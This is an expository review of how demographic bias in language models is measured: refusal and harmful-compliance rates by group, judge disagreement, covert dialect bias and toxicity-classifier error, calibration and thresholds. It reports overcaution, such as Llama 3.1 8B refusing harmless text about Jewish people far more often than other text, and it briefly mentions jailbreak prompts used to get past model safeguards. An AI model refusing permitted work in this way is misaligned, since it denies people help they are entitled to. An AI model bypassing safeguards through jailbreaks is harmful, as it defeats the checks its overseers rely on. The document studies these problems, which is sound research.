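Llama 3.1 8B also had one of its highest rates of harmful compliance, 0.19%, on hostile statements about Jewish people. It was thus unusually likely to refuse harmless text about them but no better at handling hostile text. The finding on hostile text is fragile, however, because ToxiGen has roughly 10,000 hostile statements per group, and 0.19% of those is fewer than 20 outputs.

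#### Is disability less protected?

The audit's results by group don't support its conclusion that models from all developers consistently fail to block attacks on people with disabilities. Airavata's rate of 8.99% for mental disability is the highest for any group in any model. Among the other 21 models, mental disability has the highest rate only in Qwen 2 7B, where it ties with three other groups at 0.03%, and physical disability doesn't have the highest rate in any model.

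Support for a narrower claim about mental disability is limited. Of the seven models with an overall harmful compliance rate of at least 0.15%, five had a higher rate for mental disability than overall. Outside Airavata, the difference was less than 0.4 percentage points. In DeepSeek-R1 7B, mental disability had the lowest rate of all 13 groups. The rate for physical disability was below the overall rate in all seven.

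Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that safety training data contain too few examples of attacks on disabled people. That may be true of Airavata, but the results for the other models give little reason to look for a common cause.

#### What the adjusted refusal gap measures

The audit's toxicity-adjusted refusal gap is a group's raw refusal rate minus its refusal rate after reweighting to the benchmark's overall mix of hostile and benign prompts.

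Let $h_g$ be the hostile share of the group's prompts and $h$ the hostile share of all prompts. If the model refuses a share $r_{g,\text{hostile}}$ of the group's hostile prompts and $r_{g,\text{benign}}$ of its benign ones, the subtraction simplifies to

$$\Delta_g = (h_g - h)\,(r_{g,\text{hostile}} - r_{g,\text{benign}})$$

For example, if 52% of a group's prompts are hostile, compared with 50% overall, and the model refuses 60% of hostile prompts and 10% of benign ones, the group's refusal rate is 0.02 × 50 = 1 percentage point higher than the overall rate.

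This gap measures how much the mix of prompts has raised or lowered the group's refusal rate. According to the caption of the audit's table, however, the gap indicates whether a model over-protects or under-protects the group. On that interpretation, Llama 3 8B over-protects people with physical disabilities (+1.16 points) and under-protects women (−0.96 points). But a model that refused every prompt about a group would have a gap of zero, because both refusal rates would be 100%. To find out which groups a model protects too much, readers need the refusal rates for benign prompts, or at least the adjusted rates.

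The small gaps show that prompt composition changes these refusal rates by about one percentage point at most. (The text mentions 2.16 points for the European model Teuken, but Teuken's largest gap in the table is 0.88.) The difference between 16.32% and 8.61% for Llama 3.1 8B doesn't need adjusting for prompt composition, since both figures come from benign prompts alone.

#### How much depends on the judge

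The two judges agreed closely on over-refusal. Their rates had a correlation of 0.990 across models and benchmarks, and they put Llama 3.1 8B's over-refusal on ToxiGen at 8.61% and 8.71%. For harmful compliance, the correlation was only 0.356. The Llama judge put Llama 3.1 8B's rate at 0.11%, and the Qwen judge put it at 1.12%. The judges disagreed mostly about responses that gave some help with a disclaimer or a warning.

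That difference between judges is far larger than any gap between groups in Llama 3.1 8B's harmful compliance. A ranking of groups on this measure could support a claim about the model only if it held under both judges.

One of the researchers also read 50 XSTest responses on which the judges disagreed, and reportedly agreed with the Llama judge on 47 and the Qwen judge on 41. These numbers can't both be right, because the researcher could agree with at most one judge on each response, so the two counts can't total more than 50. The appendix also reports that the judges agreed perfectly on XSTest, which would leave no disagreements to read. This check therefore gives no good reason to prefer one judge over the other.

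### When refusing is the right response

Refusing a hostile prompt is often right, so a higher refusal rate for a group can mean better protection. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) start from this view in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*. They turned 800 harmful requests into templates, such as a request for a blog post arguing that a group doesn't deserve healthcare, and inserted 41 groups into each one. Because every group gets the same harmful requests, differences in prompt composition can't explain the results.

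Among religious targets, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B all refused most often for Jews or Muslims and least often for Taoists. Among nationalities, Mexicans were always in the top three for refusals, while Americans, Canadians and the French had some of the lowest rates. Llama and Gemini also refused more often to attack transgender people than other men and women, but GPT-4o showed no significant difference by gender. The study ran each prompt only once and included no disability groups. Its labels are reliable for full refusals but much less reliable for distinguishing plain compliance from compliance with a disclaimer.

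By this standard, the three models protect Jewish people better than Taoists. On benign prompts, the same tendency to refuse would hinder anyone who wants to discuss Judaism. Comparing refusals on hostile and benign prompts can help show whether a model is better at recognizing hostility toward Jewish people or is reacting to the word "Jewish". In the first case, it should refuse more of the hostile prompts about Jewish people but no more of the benign ones, while in the second it should refuse more of both.

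The comparison is valid only if the labels "benign" and "hostile" are correct. Human raters judged only 90% of ToxiGen's supposedly neutral statements to be non-toxic. If the other 10% are hostile, a model that refused exactly those statements would have an over-refusal rate of 10%, higher than Llama 3.1 8B's 8.61%, without refusing anything harmless. The 16.32% rate for Jewish people could be partly due to more labeling errors in statements about them. The refusals quoted in the audit are clearly unjustified, but there are too few to estimate how common such refusals are.

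A better test would use the same harmless and hostile requests for every group, have people check both sets, and report the two refusal rates separately. It should also separate requests for hate speech, where refusing is a good response, from prompts that only repeat a prejudice. Explaining why a prejudice is false may be more useful than declining to discuss it, so a lower refusal rate on those prompts is not necessarily worse.

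### Bias without toxic text or refusals

Some biases appear only when a model makes a judgment about someone, such as choosing an adjective to describe them or a job for them. Researchers call these biases covert when the prompt doesn't name the person's demographic group.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, tested 12 language models for covert bias using pairs of tweets with the same meaning. In each pair, one tweet is in African American English ("I be so happy when I wake up") and the other in standard American English ("I am so happy when I wake up"). They put each tweet into a sentence such as "A person who says '...' tends to be" and compared how likely the model was to continue it with various adjectives. They also used unpaired tweets, which are less controlled but closer to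 how people write.

When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4 favored adjectives such as "intelligent" and "ambitious", but the adjectives it associated most strongly with speakers of African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". In hypothetical trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models together chose conviction in 68.7% of cases for African American English and 62.1% for standard English. For first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. A low toxicity rate would not show these differences, because a toxicity classifier would not flag a word like "convicted".

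To see whether safety training helps, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favorability of the adjectives the models associated with African Americans rose from −0.22 to 1.05. For speakers of African American English, it hardly changed (−1.15 and −1.03).

Other differences between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 could have contributed to this result. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) makes a better-controlled comparison between the pretrained and chat versions of Llama 3 70B. Asked directly whether "black" goes with negative words, guilt or weapons, the pretrained model gave biased answers 49.6% of the time and the chat model 8.1%. In an indirect test, the models matched "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet". An unbiased model would match "black" with the negative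 word half the time. The pretrained model did so 64.1% of the time and the chat model 91.4%.

This result may not mean that training made covert racism much worse, because the indirect test is ambiguous. When Sun and colleagues used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the chat model matched the Black names with the negative words only 38.5% of the time. When they made clear that the words were colors, the figure was 93.6%, close to the original 91.4%. The chat model apparently treated "black" as a color, so much of the original figure may reflect associations with colors rather than people. *Aligned but Blind* instead suggests that safety training has no effect when the model does not process the words as referring to race. In support of this, making a smaller Llama 3 model process the words as races lowered its bias from 97.3% to 71.2%. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found that in even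 smaller Llama 3.2 models, explicit bias fell during safety training while implicit bias stayed about the same.

Later tests have also found dialect bias in newer chat models. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate the same paired tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. All three gave standard English higher scores for positive traits and lower scores for negative ones. The difference divided by its standard deviation, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 medium, was between 0.59 and 0.69 for "articulation" and below 0.2 for "determination". Articulation is a weak test of prejudice because a model may just be rating how closely a tweet follows standard grammar. The differences in politeness and intelligence are harder to explain this way.

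The bias grew when the models saw both tweets at once, by about half on average in DeepSeek-V3. An employer who asks a model to rank applicants could therefore get more biased results than one who has it score each application separately. Naming the dialect made little difference or reduced the bias when the models rated tweets separately, but it increased the bias in DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT-4 model in side-by-side comparisons. This only partly conflicts with the earlier finding that models are positive when race is explicit, because Kondapally and colleagues named the dialect and not the speaker's race.

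The problem extends beyond American English. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports mostly moderate to large effects against writers of German dialects. In Llama 3.1 70B, the direction of the effects stayed the same across three wordings of the prompt. One exception was friendliness, where the association contradicted the usual stereotype.

Changing the prompt doesn't reliably remove dialect bias. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), assigning the model a role or asking it to reason step by step reduced it in Claude Haiku. In Llama 3.2, the same techniques widened the difference in bias scores between African American and standard English from 1.19 points to 1.47 and 1.95.

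## Classifier errors that differ between groups

Every toxicity rate reported so far depends on a classifier's labels, and classifiers make mistakes. Mistakes that are equally common for all groups usually make a real gap look smaller, but mistakes that are more common for one group can hide a real gap or make a gap appear where none exists.

### What a toxicity score measures

Two classifiers can disagree without either being wrong if they define toxicity differently. Perspective API's definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service. They point out that the people who labeled its training data followed a looser rule, which counted a comment as toxic if it was either rude or likely to drive people away. They also question whether toxic comments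 drive people away at all, citing an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds.

ToxiGen's classifier was trained on that dataset's mostly slur-free statements, so it should detect hostility toward a group even when the wording is polite. For example, it should flag a calm claim that some group is less intelligent than others, but Perspective may give the same sentence a low score. Perspective may give a high score to someone swearing at a late bus, which ToxiGen's classifier should not flag.

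A toxicity score doesn't identify the target of an attack. As the example of the Mexican neighbours' landlord showed, an output can be toxic without attacking the group in the prompt. Perspective's separate "identity attack" score is closer to what a group comparison needs, but it doesn't identify the group attacked either. If a model continues a prompt about Muslims with an insult to Jewish people, the output still counts towards the rate for Muslims. To measure attacks on a group, someone has to record the target of each toxic output.

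### Why errors depend on the group

In 2018, Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw reported that Perspective gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". This happened because words like "gay" appeared disproportionately often in abusive comments in the training data.

Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019), in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, measured this imbalance in Civil Comments, a large collection of reader comments that people have labeled for toxicity. Of the comments that mentioned an identity, 14.9% were toxic, compared with 6.8% of the others. An identity word is therefore evidence of toxicity in these data, and a classifier that uses it will be right more often overall, but it will also wrongly flag more harmless comments that mention a group. In the classifiers that Reichert and colleagues trained, the false-positive rate (the share of non-toxic comments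 flagged as toxic) was two to three times as high for comments that mentioned an identity as for those that didn't.

They then tried to fix this by retraining on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments with and without identity words. In one of their neural networks, the false-positive rate rose from 3% to 11% for comments with identity words and from 1% to 6% for the others. The ratio between the two rates fell, but the difference grew from 2 percentage points to 5. The difference matters more than the ratio when measuring a gap between groups, so retraining would have made the comparison worse.

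Dialect causes similar errors. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarizes the main findings. In 2019, Sap and colleagues showed that classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. Davidson and colleagues found a bias in the same direction with all five datasets they tried. More recently, Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested Toxic-BERT, an open classifier trained on comments that Jigsaw released. Its average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for African American English as for standard American English, and its score for "identity hate" was 8.8 times as high. (Averages like these show bias only if the texts in the two dialects are equally toxic in content.)

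Dialect affects a group-wise toxicity test only if the model writes in it, for example when a pretrained model continues a prompt about a Black character with that character's speech. Chat models may do this less. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) found that the reward models used in preference training often score mainstream English above African American English and steer conversations toward it even when the user writes in dialect. Classifier errors on dialect are therefore more likely to distort the measured toxicity rates of pretrained models than those of chat models.

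#### What recent audits found

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial services in 2024 on several datasets, each with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic texts. The table shows the results for ToxiGen, where most hostility is implicit, and Civil Comments, where most is open.

| Service | ToxiGen: harmless texts flagged | ToxiGen: toxic texts missed | Civil Comments: harmless texts flagged | Civil Comments: toxic texts missed |
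|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 1.2% | 75.4% | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| OpenAI | 5.6% | 33.2% | 17.1% | 25.6% |
| Amazon | 7.2% | 51.9% | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% | 63.9% | 20.4% | 28.1% |
| Google | 39.1% | 35.5% | 58.4% | 1.8% |

Perspective rarely flagged harmless ToxiGen statements but missed three-quarters of the toxic ones. The 33.2% miss rate reported for OpenAI's service is probably an error, because its reported accuracy on the same test, 70.3%, implies that it missed about 54%. These figures may overstate how well the services perform, since the audit used only texts on which all the annotators agreed.

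The errors also varied by group. Google's service flagged 385 of the audit's 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, although only half of the 400 were toxic. At least 185 of the flagged statements were therefore harmless, so a toxicity rate from this service would be almost useless for judging what a model writes about Jewish people. In the same audit, Perspective scored a toxic ToxiGen statement higher than a harmless one most often for statements about women (90% of the time) and least often for statements about Latinos (72%).

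People say different things about different groups, so these differences may partly come from the texts. To isolate the effect of the identity word, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues also swapped identity words in short sentences, for example changing "Being gay is great" to "Being straight is great". Terms for LGBTQ+ people raised the score in every service. The word "gay" had a much larger effect (0.24 on average) than the label "LGBTQ+" (0.05), so the result depends on which term a prompt uses. Terms for Muslims and Jewish people raised Amazon's scores in particular.

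Terms for Latinos lowered the score in most of the tests, compared with terms for white people. This does not support the idea that the group's name alone raises the score, which could help explain the high rates for Latinos and Mexicans in pretrained models. But those rates came from ToxiGen's own classifier, which the audit did not include. Running the same swaps on that classifier would show whether the name alone raises its scores, and would add little work to any study that uses it.

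### How the errors change a group gap

Let $\pi_g$ be the true toxicity rate for group $g$, meaning the share of outputs that really are toxic. The classifier's sensitivity, $\text{Se}_g$, is the share of these that it flags. Its specificity, $\text{Sp}_g$, is the share of non-toxic outputs that it correctly leaves alone. The observed rate $R_g$ combines correct flags and false alarms:

$$R_g = \text{Se}_g\,\pi_g + (1-\text{Sp}_g)(1-\pi_g)$$

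Suppose a model writes 1,000 outputs about each of two groups, and 100 of each are toxic. The classifier has a sensitivity of 80% for both groups, so it finds 80 toxic outputs in each set. Its specificity is 98% for group A and 90% for group B, so it also flags 18 of A's 900 harmless outputs and 90 of B's. The observed rates are 9.8% for A and 17% for B, a gap of 7.2 percentage points, although the true rate is 10% for both groups.

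When two groups have the same true rate $\pi$, the observed gap is

$$R_A - R_B = (\text{Se}_A-\text{Se}_B)\,\pi + (\text{Sp}_B-\text{Sp}_A)(1-\pi)$$

If 10% of the outputs about each group are toxic, a one-point difference between groups in the classifier's specificity changes the measured gap by 0.9 points, while a one-point difference in sensitivity changes it by only 0.1. False alarms matter more because there are nine times as many harmless outputs as toxic ones. False alarms triggered by identity words are therefore a bigger threat to most comparisons than missed implicit hate.

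If the classifier makes equally many errors for both groups, it can't create a gap, but it shrinks a real one:

$$R_A - R_B = (\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1)(\pi_A-\pi_B)$$

With Perspective's error rates on ToxiGen, the first factor is 0.246 + 0.988 − 1 = 0.234, so a true gap of 20 points would be measured as less than 5 points.

The formula also helps to interpret Llama 2-Chat's observed rates of zero. The classifier raised no false alarms on these outputs, and either the model wrote nothing toxic or the classifier missed all of it. The classifier could have missed toxic text, since a similar one missed all the harmful refusals in Chehbouni's study.

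A classifier with high overall accuracy can still produce misleading results. In *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) compared Perspective with human labels on 448,000 comments from Civil Comments. Perspective was right 92% of the time, but it wrongly flagged comments as toxic more often when they disclosed the writer's race or ethnicity. Comments with more likes appeared slightly less toxic when the analysis used Perspective's labels, but no such relationship was detectable with human labels. A measured difference in toxicity between demographic groups could be spurious in the same way.

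### Correcting the rates

A researcher who knows the error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

$$\pi_g = \frac{R_g+\text{Sp}_g-1}{\text{Se}_g+\text{Sp}_g-1}$$

In the example, this gives 0.078 / 0.78 = 10% for group A and 0.07 / 0.70 = 10% for group B. Epidemiologists call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on using an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language models that label outputs.

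The correction needs human labels for each group. People read a sample of the tested model's responses to prompts about that group and judge which are toxic. The responses they judge toxic are used to estimate the classifier's sensitivity, and the rest are used to estimate its specificity. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) apply the formula to each group separately, using that group's error rates.

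Pooling the labels to save work can widen a false gap between groups. If a researcher used the average specificity of 94% for both groups in the example, the corrected rates would be 5.1% for A and 14.9% for B. The false gap would grow from 7.2 points to 9.7.

#### How much uncertainty the correction adds

Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from a limited number of labels. If a group has $n$ outputs in the main test, and people have labeled $m$ toxic and $r$ non-toxic outputs to estimate the error rates, the variance of the corrected rate is

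$$\frac{1}{(\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1)^2}\left[\frac{R(1-R)}{n}+\frac{\text{Se}(1-\text{Se})\,\pi^2}{m}+\frac{\text{Sp}(1-\text{Sp})(1-\pi)^2}{r}\right]$$

The first term in the brackets is the ordinary sampling error, and the other two come from not knowing the error rates exactly. Dividing by a number below 1 enlarges all three, and enlarges them much more when the classifier is poor.

Suppose each group in the example has 500 outputs in the main test, plus 100 toxic and 100 non-toxic outputs with human labels. Without correction, the gap is 7.2 points with a 95% margin of error of about 4.2, so it looks real. After correction, the gap is zero with a margin of about 10. The false finding has gone, but a true gap of several points in either direction remains possible. Labeling 1,000 non-toxic outputs per group instead of 100 would reduce the margin to about 6.5 points. (These figures treat all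 outputs as independent.)

Edwards and colleagues give a medical example of how imprecise a corrected estimate can be. A rapid HIV test was positive for 5.3% of 225 pregnant women. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%, but the standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. The standard error was this large mainly because the study used to estimate specificity included only 32 people without HIV.

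Labeled toxic outputs can also be hard to collect. If 10% of a model's outputs are toxic, people have to read a random sample of about 1,000 to find 100 toxic ones. If only 0.1% are toxic, they have to read about 100,000. It is quicker to label a larger share of the outputs that the classifier flagged, but the researcher then has to weight the results to correct for this selection, or the classifier's sensitivity will look too high.

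Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) warn in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* that corrected rates can be negative. If a classifier's estimated specificity is 98% but it flags only 0.5% of a chat model's outputs, the formula gives a true rate of about −2%. This can happen by chance, but it may also mean that the 98% estimate came from a different kind of text and doesn't apply to this model's outputs.

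Researchers can instead start with the share of the labeled sample that people judged toxic, then adjust it if the classifier flagged a larger or smaller share of the full test than of that sample. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, finds that a version of this method is the more reliable choice when the classifier is poor. The method still needs labeled outputs from each group and each model.

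### Errors on text from chat models

Error rates measured on one kind of text may not hold for another, which is a problem when comparing pretrained and chat models. ToxiGen's classifier was trained on machine-written statements of about 18 words, whereas a chat answer may run to several paragraphs. According to Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation did not mention. The average GPT-3.5 Turbo output in Jain's experiment was slightly longer than that. An answer that begins politely and becomes hostile only after that point could therefore receive a low score.

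Chat answers also quote offensive language to reject it. If a user's message contains a slur, a good answer might repeat the word and explain why it is dehumanizing. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić et al., 2024) found that even recent language models often confused quoting harmful language with using it, and therefore flagged replies that argued against hate speech. A model that explains why a prejudice is wrong could have a higher toxicity rate than one that refuses to discuss it. This error would inflate the rate most for groups whose prompts contain the most slurs. It can't have been common in Meta's test of Llama 2-Chat, where the classifier flagged almost nothing, but that test used ToxiGen's statements, few of which contain slurs to quote.

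The best direct evidence on how classifiers handle model-written text comes from Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *HateBench*. They asked six language models for positive, neutral and negative text about 34 groups, using both ordinary prompts and "jailbreak" prompts that bypass the models' safeguards. People labeled each output as hateful, not hateful or a refusal. The researchers then removed the refusals and tested eight classifiers on the remaining 7,838 texts.

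Perspective correctly passed 81.5% of the non-hateful texts from GPT-3.5 but only 46.3% of those from GPT-4. If neither model had written anything hateful, Perspective would still have flagged 18.5% of GPT-3.5's texts and 53.7% of GPT-4's. Shen and colleagues attribute the difference partly to swearing, which occurred in 17% of GPT-3.5's non-hateful texts and 53% of GPT-4's. Some of these texts used swear words to praise a group. The jailbreak prompts may have encouraged this style, so the error rates are probably lower on ordinary chat answers. The results still show that a classifier's specificity can differ greatly between two models from the same company.

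The groups for which Perspective worked best also changed. Shen and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine false alarms and misses into one number, where 1 is perfect:

| Text about | Written by people | Written by models |
|---|---|---|
| Bisexual people | 0.847 | 0.751 |
| Lesbian people | 0.836 | 0.675 |
| Gay people | 0.804 | 0.667 |
| Straight people | 0.757 | 0.834 |

Perspective did worst on straight people when people wrote the text and best on them when models wrote it. A researcher who checked Perspective on social media posts and then used it on model outputs would have expected more errors for the wrong group.

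Fiedler shows that when researchers estimate error rates once and reuse them for several models, the corrected comparison can favor the wrong model with high confidence. The experiments used a language model to grade two other models' answers to exam questions, but the same formulas apply to toxicity. On biology questions, one grader's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. In simulations with a weak grader and a large difference in this value between models, the correction was worse than no correction.

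Classifier sensitivity is harder to estimate for safer chat models because they produce few toxic answers. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and Kolbe, 2026) repeated parts of Shen's study and found that newer models have safeguards against writing hateful text. Researchers can get more toxic answers with jailbreak prompts or from older models, but a classifier may detect these more or less reliably than the rare toxic answers in ordinary use.

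### Who decides which outputs are toxic

Sensitivity and specificity compare a classifier with human labels, so they depend on whose labels researchers treat as correct. In the 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive after learning that its author probably wrote in African American English. A 2022 study by Sap and colleagues, which *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* also summarizes, found that annotators who scored higher on a measure of racism were less likely to call anti-Black text toxic and more likely to see toxicity in African American English. Nobody outside Jigsaw can check Perspective for such effects, because Jigsaw has not published who labeled the training data.

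Expert readers also disagree with some published labels, so some of a classifier's measured errors are errors in the labels. Members of Hartmann and Oueslati's team read a sample of the errors in their audit. They called the text hateful in 13% of their judgments on Perspective's supposed false alarms, and not hateful in 11% of their judgments on the hateful texts it had supposedly missed.

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested whether members of a targeted group judge toxicity differently from outsiders. The researchers took 2,520 ToxiGen statements about eight groups and had GPT-4o write surrounding comments for many of them, which brought the total to 6,822 posts. Three members of the targeted group and three outsiders rated how toxic each post would be to that group on a scale from 1 to 5, and scores above 3 counted as toxic. All 828 raters lived in the United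 States.

Group members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders more often saw toxicity where members did not, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ+ people, Jewish people and Black people. But for posts about Asians, outsiders more often missed toxicity that Asian raters saw. Disagreements on posts about Latinos, Mexicans and Muslims were more evenly balanced.

The 27.5% is hard to interpret without a baseline, because raters also disagree within groups. Agreement among all raters, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.30 for posts about LGBTQ+ people to 0.47 for posts about women. With agreement this low, two panels of three people from the same group would reach different verdicts on many posts. The consistent direction of the disagreements is better evidence than their number that members and outsiders really do judge posts differently.

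The choice of raters can decide which group appears to be treated worse, even with no classifier involved, if outsiders judge more outputs toxic than group members do for one group but fewer for another. For example, outsiders might judge 20% of a model's outputs about women and 17% of its outputs about Asians to be toxic, while women judge the rate for women to be 16% and Asians judge the rate for Asians to be 20%.

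Existing classifiers matched the group members' labels poorly. On a test set of 669 posts, Perspective was right 58.6% of the time and OpenAI's moderation service 63.6%. About 40% of the posts in the dataset are toxic, so labeling every post harmless would be right about 60% of the time. Perspective's accuracy ranged from 50.7% for posts about Black people to 69.2% for posts about women, but each group had only about 80 posts, so part of that difference could be chance.

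#### The case for and against using the group's own ratings

Suvarna and colleagues argue that ratings by group members should be the gold standard. Members are more likely to recognize a coded insult or a reclaimed slur, and they bear the harm. It also seems odd to let non-Muslims overrule Muslims on whether a statement is toxic to Muslims.

Their training experiment adds less support than they suggest. They trained the same model on labels from members, from outsiders, and from both combined, and its accuracy was 75.2%, 72.3% and 74.9% respectively. But the test also used members' labels as the correct answers, which gave the model trained on those labels an advantage. Even so, it beat the model trained on combined labels by only 0.3 points, or about two posts.

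One objection, which Suvarna and colleagues acknowledge, is that an average hides the range of opinions within a group and the experience of people who belong to several groups. A panel of three Asian Americans may not represent a category that covers dozens of nationalities, let alone Asians outside the United States.

A more serious problem for comparisons between groups is that each group would have its own judges. If women give the highest ratings on the 1-to-5 scale less often than Asians do, the rate for women will be lower even if the outputs are equally hostile. Ratings by members may be the best measure of how much of the text would offend the people it is about, and still be a poor basis for saying that one group is worse off than another.

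Using the same outside panel for every group avoids this problem, but what the panel overlooks differs from group to group, as the results for women and Asians show. Asking language models to imitate raters from each group doesn't yet solve this. In *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling*, Atil, Passonneau and Mehrabi (2026) tried several ways of prompting models to judge posts as, for example, a Black woman or an Asian man would. No single method worked best for all models and identities, and none worked well for Hispanic women.

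A more informative design would have a panel from each group rate the outputs about both groups. Researchers could then see whether one panel is stricter in general or only about text that targets its own group, and could calculate the gap once with each panel's labels. If both panels find more toxicity in the outputs about group A, the choice of panel can't explain the direction of the gap.

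## Thresholds, retrained classifiers and language-model judges

The measured toxicity gap between groups can change even when the tested model and its outputs stay the same. Researchers choose different thresholds, companies retrain their classifiers, and many teams now label the outputs with a language model instead of a classifier. These changes are in addition to the errors that a fixed classifier makes.

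### What a score of 0.5 means

According to a passage of Jigsaw's documentation that a user copied to GitHub, a Perspective score of 0.8 means that 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic. That can be right only for a particular mix of toxic and non-toxic comments. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues report that Jigsaw normalized the scores on a dataset with equal numbers of each, and real text rarely has that mix.

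Suppose a score $s$ is a correct probability when half of all texts are toxic. If the true share is $\pi$ instead, and the toxic and non-toxic texts otherwise resemble those in the balanced dataset, then Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{toxic}\mid s)=\frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi+(1-s)(1-\pi)}$$

For $s=0.5$ this is $\pi$. If 5% of a model's outputs are toxic, an output that scores 0.5 has a 5% chance of being toxic. The chance rises to about 11% at a score of 0.7, 32% at 0.9 and 50% at 0.95.

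*Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection* (Vidgen, Staton and colleagues, 2020) compared Perspective's scores with human labels on tweets to candidates in the UK's 2017 general election. Five people labeled each of 1,000 tweets, 50 from each twentieth of the score range. If the scores were probabilities, about 500 of the tweets would be toxic, but the annotators found between 12 and 103. A score of about 0.7 corresponded to a probability of only about 0.2. The formula gives the same result if roughly 10% of tweets are toxic.

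Because annotators differ widely, it is also unclear which "8 out of 10 people" the documentation refers to. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic.

Vidgen and colleagues recommend recalibration: labeling a sample of texts and fitting a curve that converts each score into the share of texts that people call toxic. On held-out tweets, this reduced the average squared error from 0.25 to 0.06. Researchers can then add up the probabilities instead of applying a threshold, so 50 outputs with a probability of 0.2 count as 10 toxic outputs. Comparing groups requires a separate curve for each group, because the share of texts that people call toxic at a given score can differ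 between groups.

### How a threshold can reverse a gap

Suppose a model writes ten outputs about each of two groups, and the classifier gives them these scores:

- group A: 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.52, 0.55, 0.58, 0.63, 0.82
- group B: 0.03, 0.06, 0.09, 0.11, 0.15, 0.22, 0.34, 0.74, 0.85, 0.91

| Threshold | Rate for A | Rate for B | Gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 30% | +20 points |
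| 0.6 | 20% | 30% | −10 points |
| 0.7 | 10% | 30% | −20 points |
| 0.8 | 10% | 20% | −10 points |

At a threshold of 0.5 the model looks worse for A, and at any of the higher thresholds it looks worse for B. Real scores could follow this pattern if the model writes more open abuse about B, while A's name alone raises the score of harmless sentences to just above 0.5. The outputs about A could also really be mildly rude more often. The scores don't show which explanation is right, so someone has to read the outputs that scored between 0.5 and 0.7.

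Published studies use different thresholds. Gehman and colleagues used 0.5, Vidgen and colleagues give 0.8 as Perspective's recommendation, and Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers often picked a value such as 0.7 without explaining or even reporting it. The choice matters most when there are few toxic texts. One candidate in the election data, Ivan Lewis, received ten tweets that scored above 0.7 but only two above 0.8. Researchers can calculate the gap between groups at several thresholds without rescoring the texts, and a gap that changes sign between thresholds is weak evidence about the model.

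### How retraining changed old results

Vidgen and colleagues understood Jigsaw's normalization as a way to keep 0.8 a useful threshold for moderators whenever the company updated its classifier, but it did not keep research results stable. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the RealToxicityPrompts dataset with Perspective in February 2023, more than two years after the dataset's release. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 moved the other way. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a fall of 46%, although the paper gives 49%. Gehman and colleagues had chosen 25,000 full sentences from the highest quarter of the score range, and only 5,228 were still in it after the rescoring.

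Many of the changes look like improvements. The score for the start of a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for one about tiny plastic balls in cosmetics fell from 0.76 to 0.03. Scores for some inventive swear words rose steeply. But scores from a better classifier still aren't comparable with earlier results. Words such as "black" and "white" were common in the prompts that were no longer rated toxic, so retraining may have affected some groups' rates more than others. If so, a gap between groups measured in 2020 could shrink by 2023 even if the model wrote the same text.

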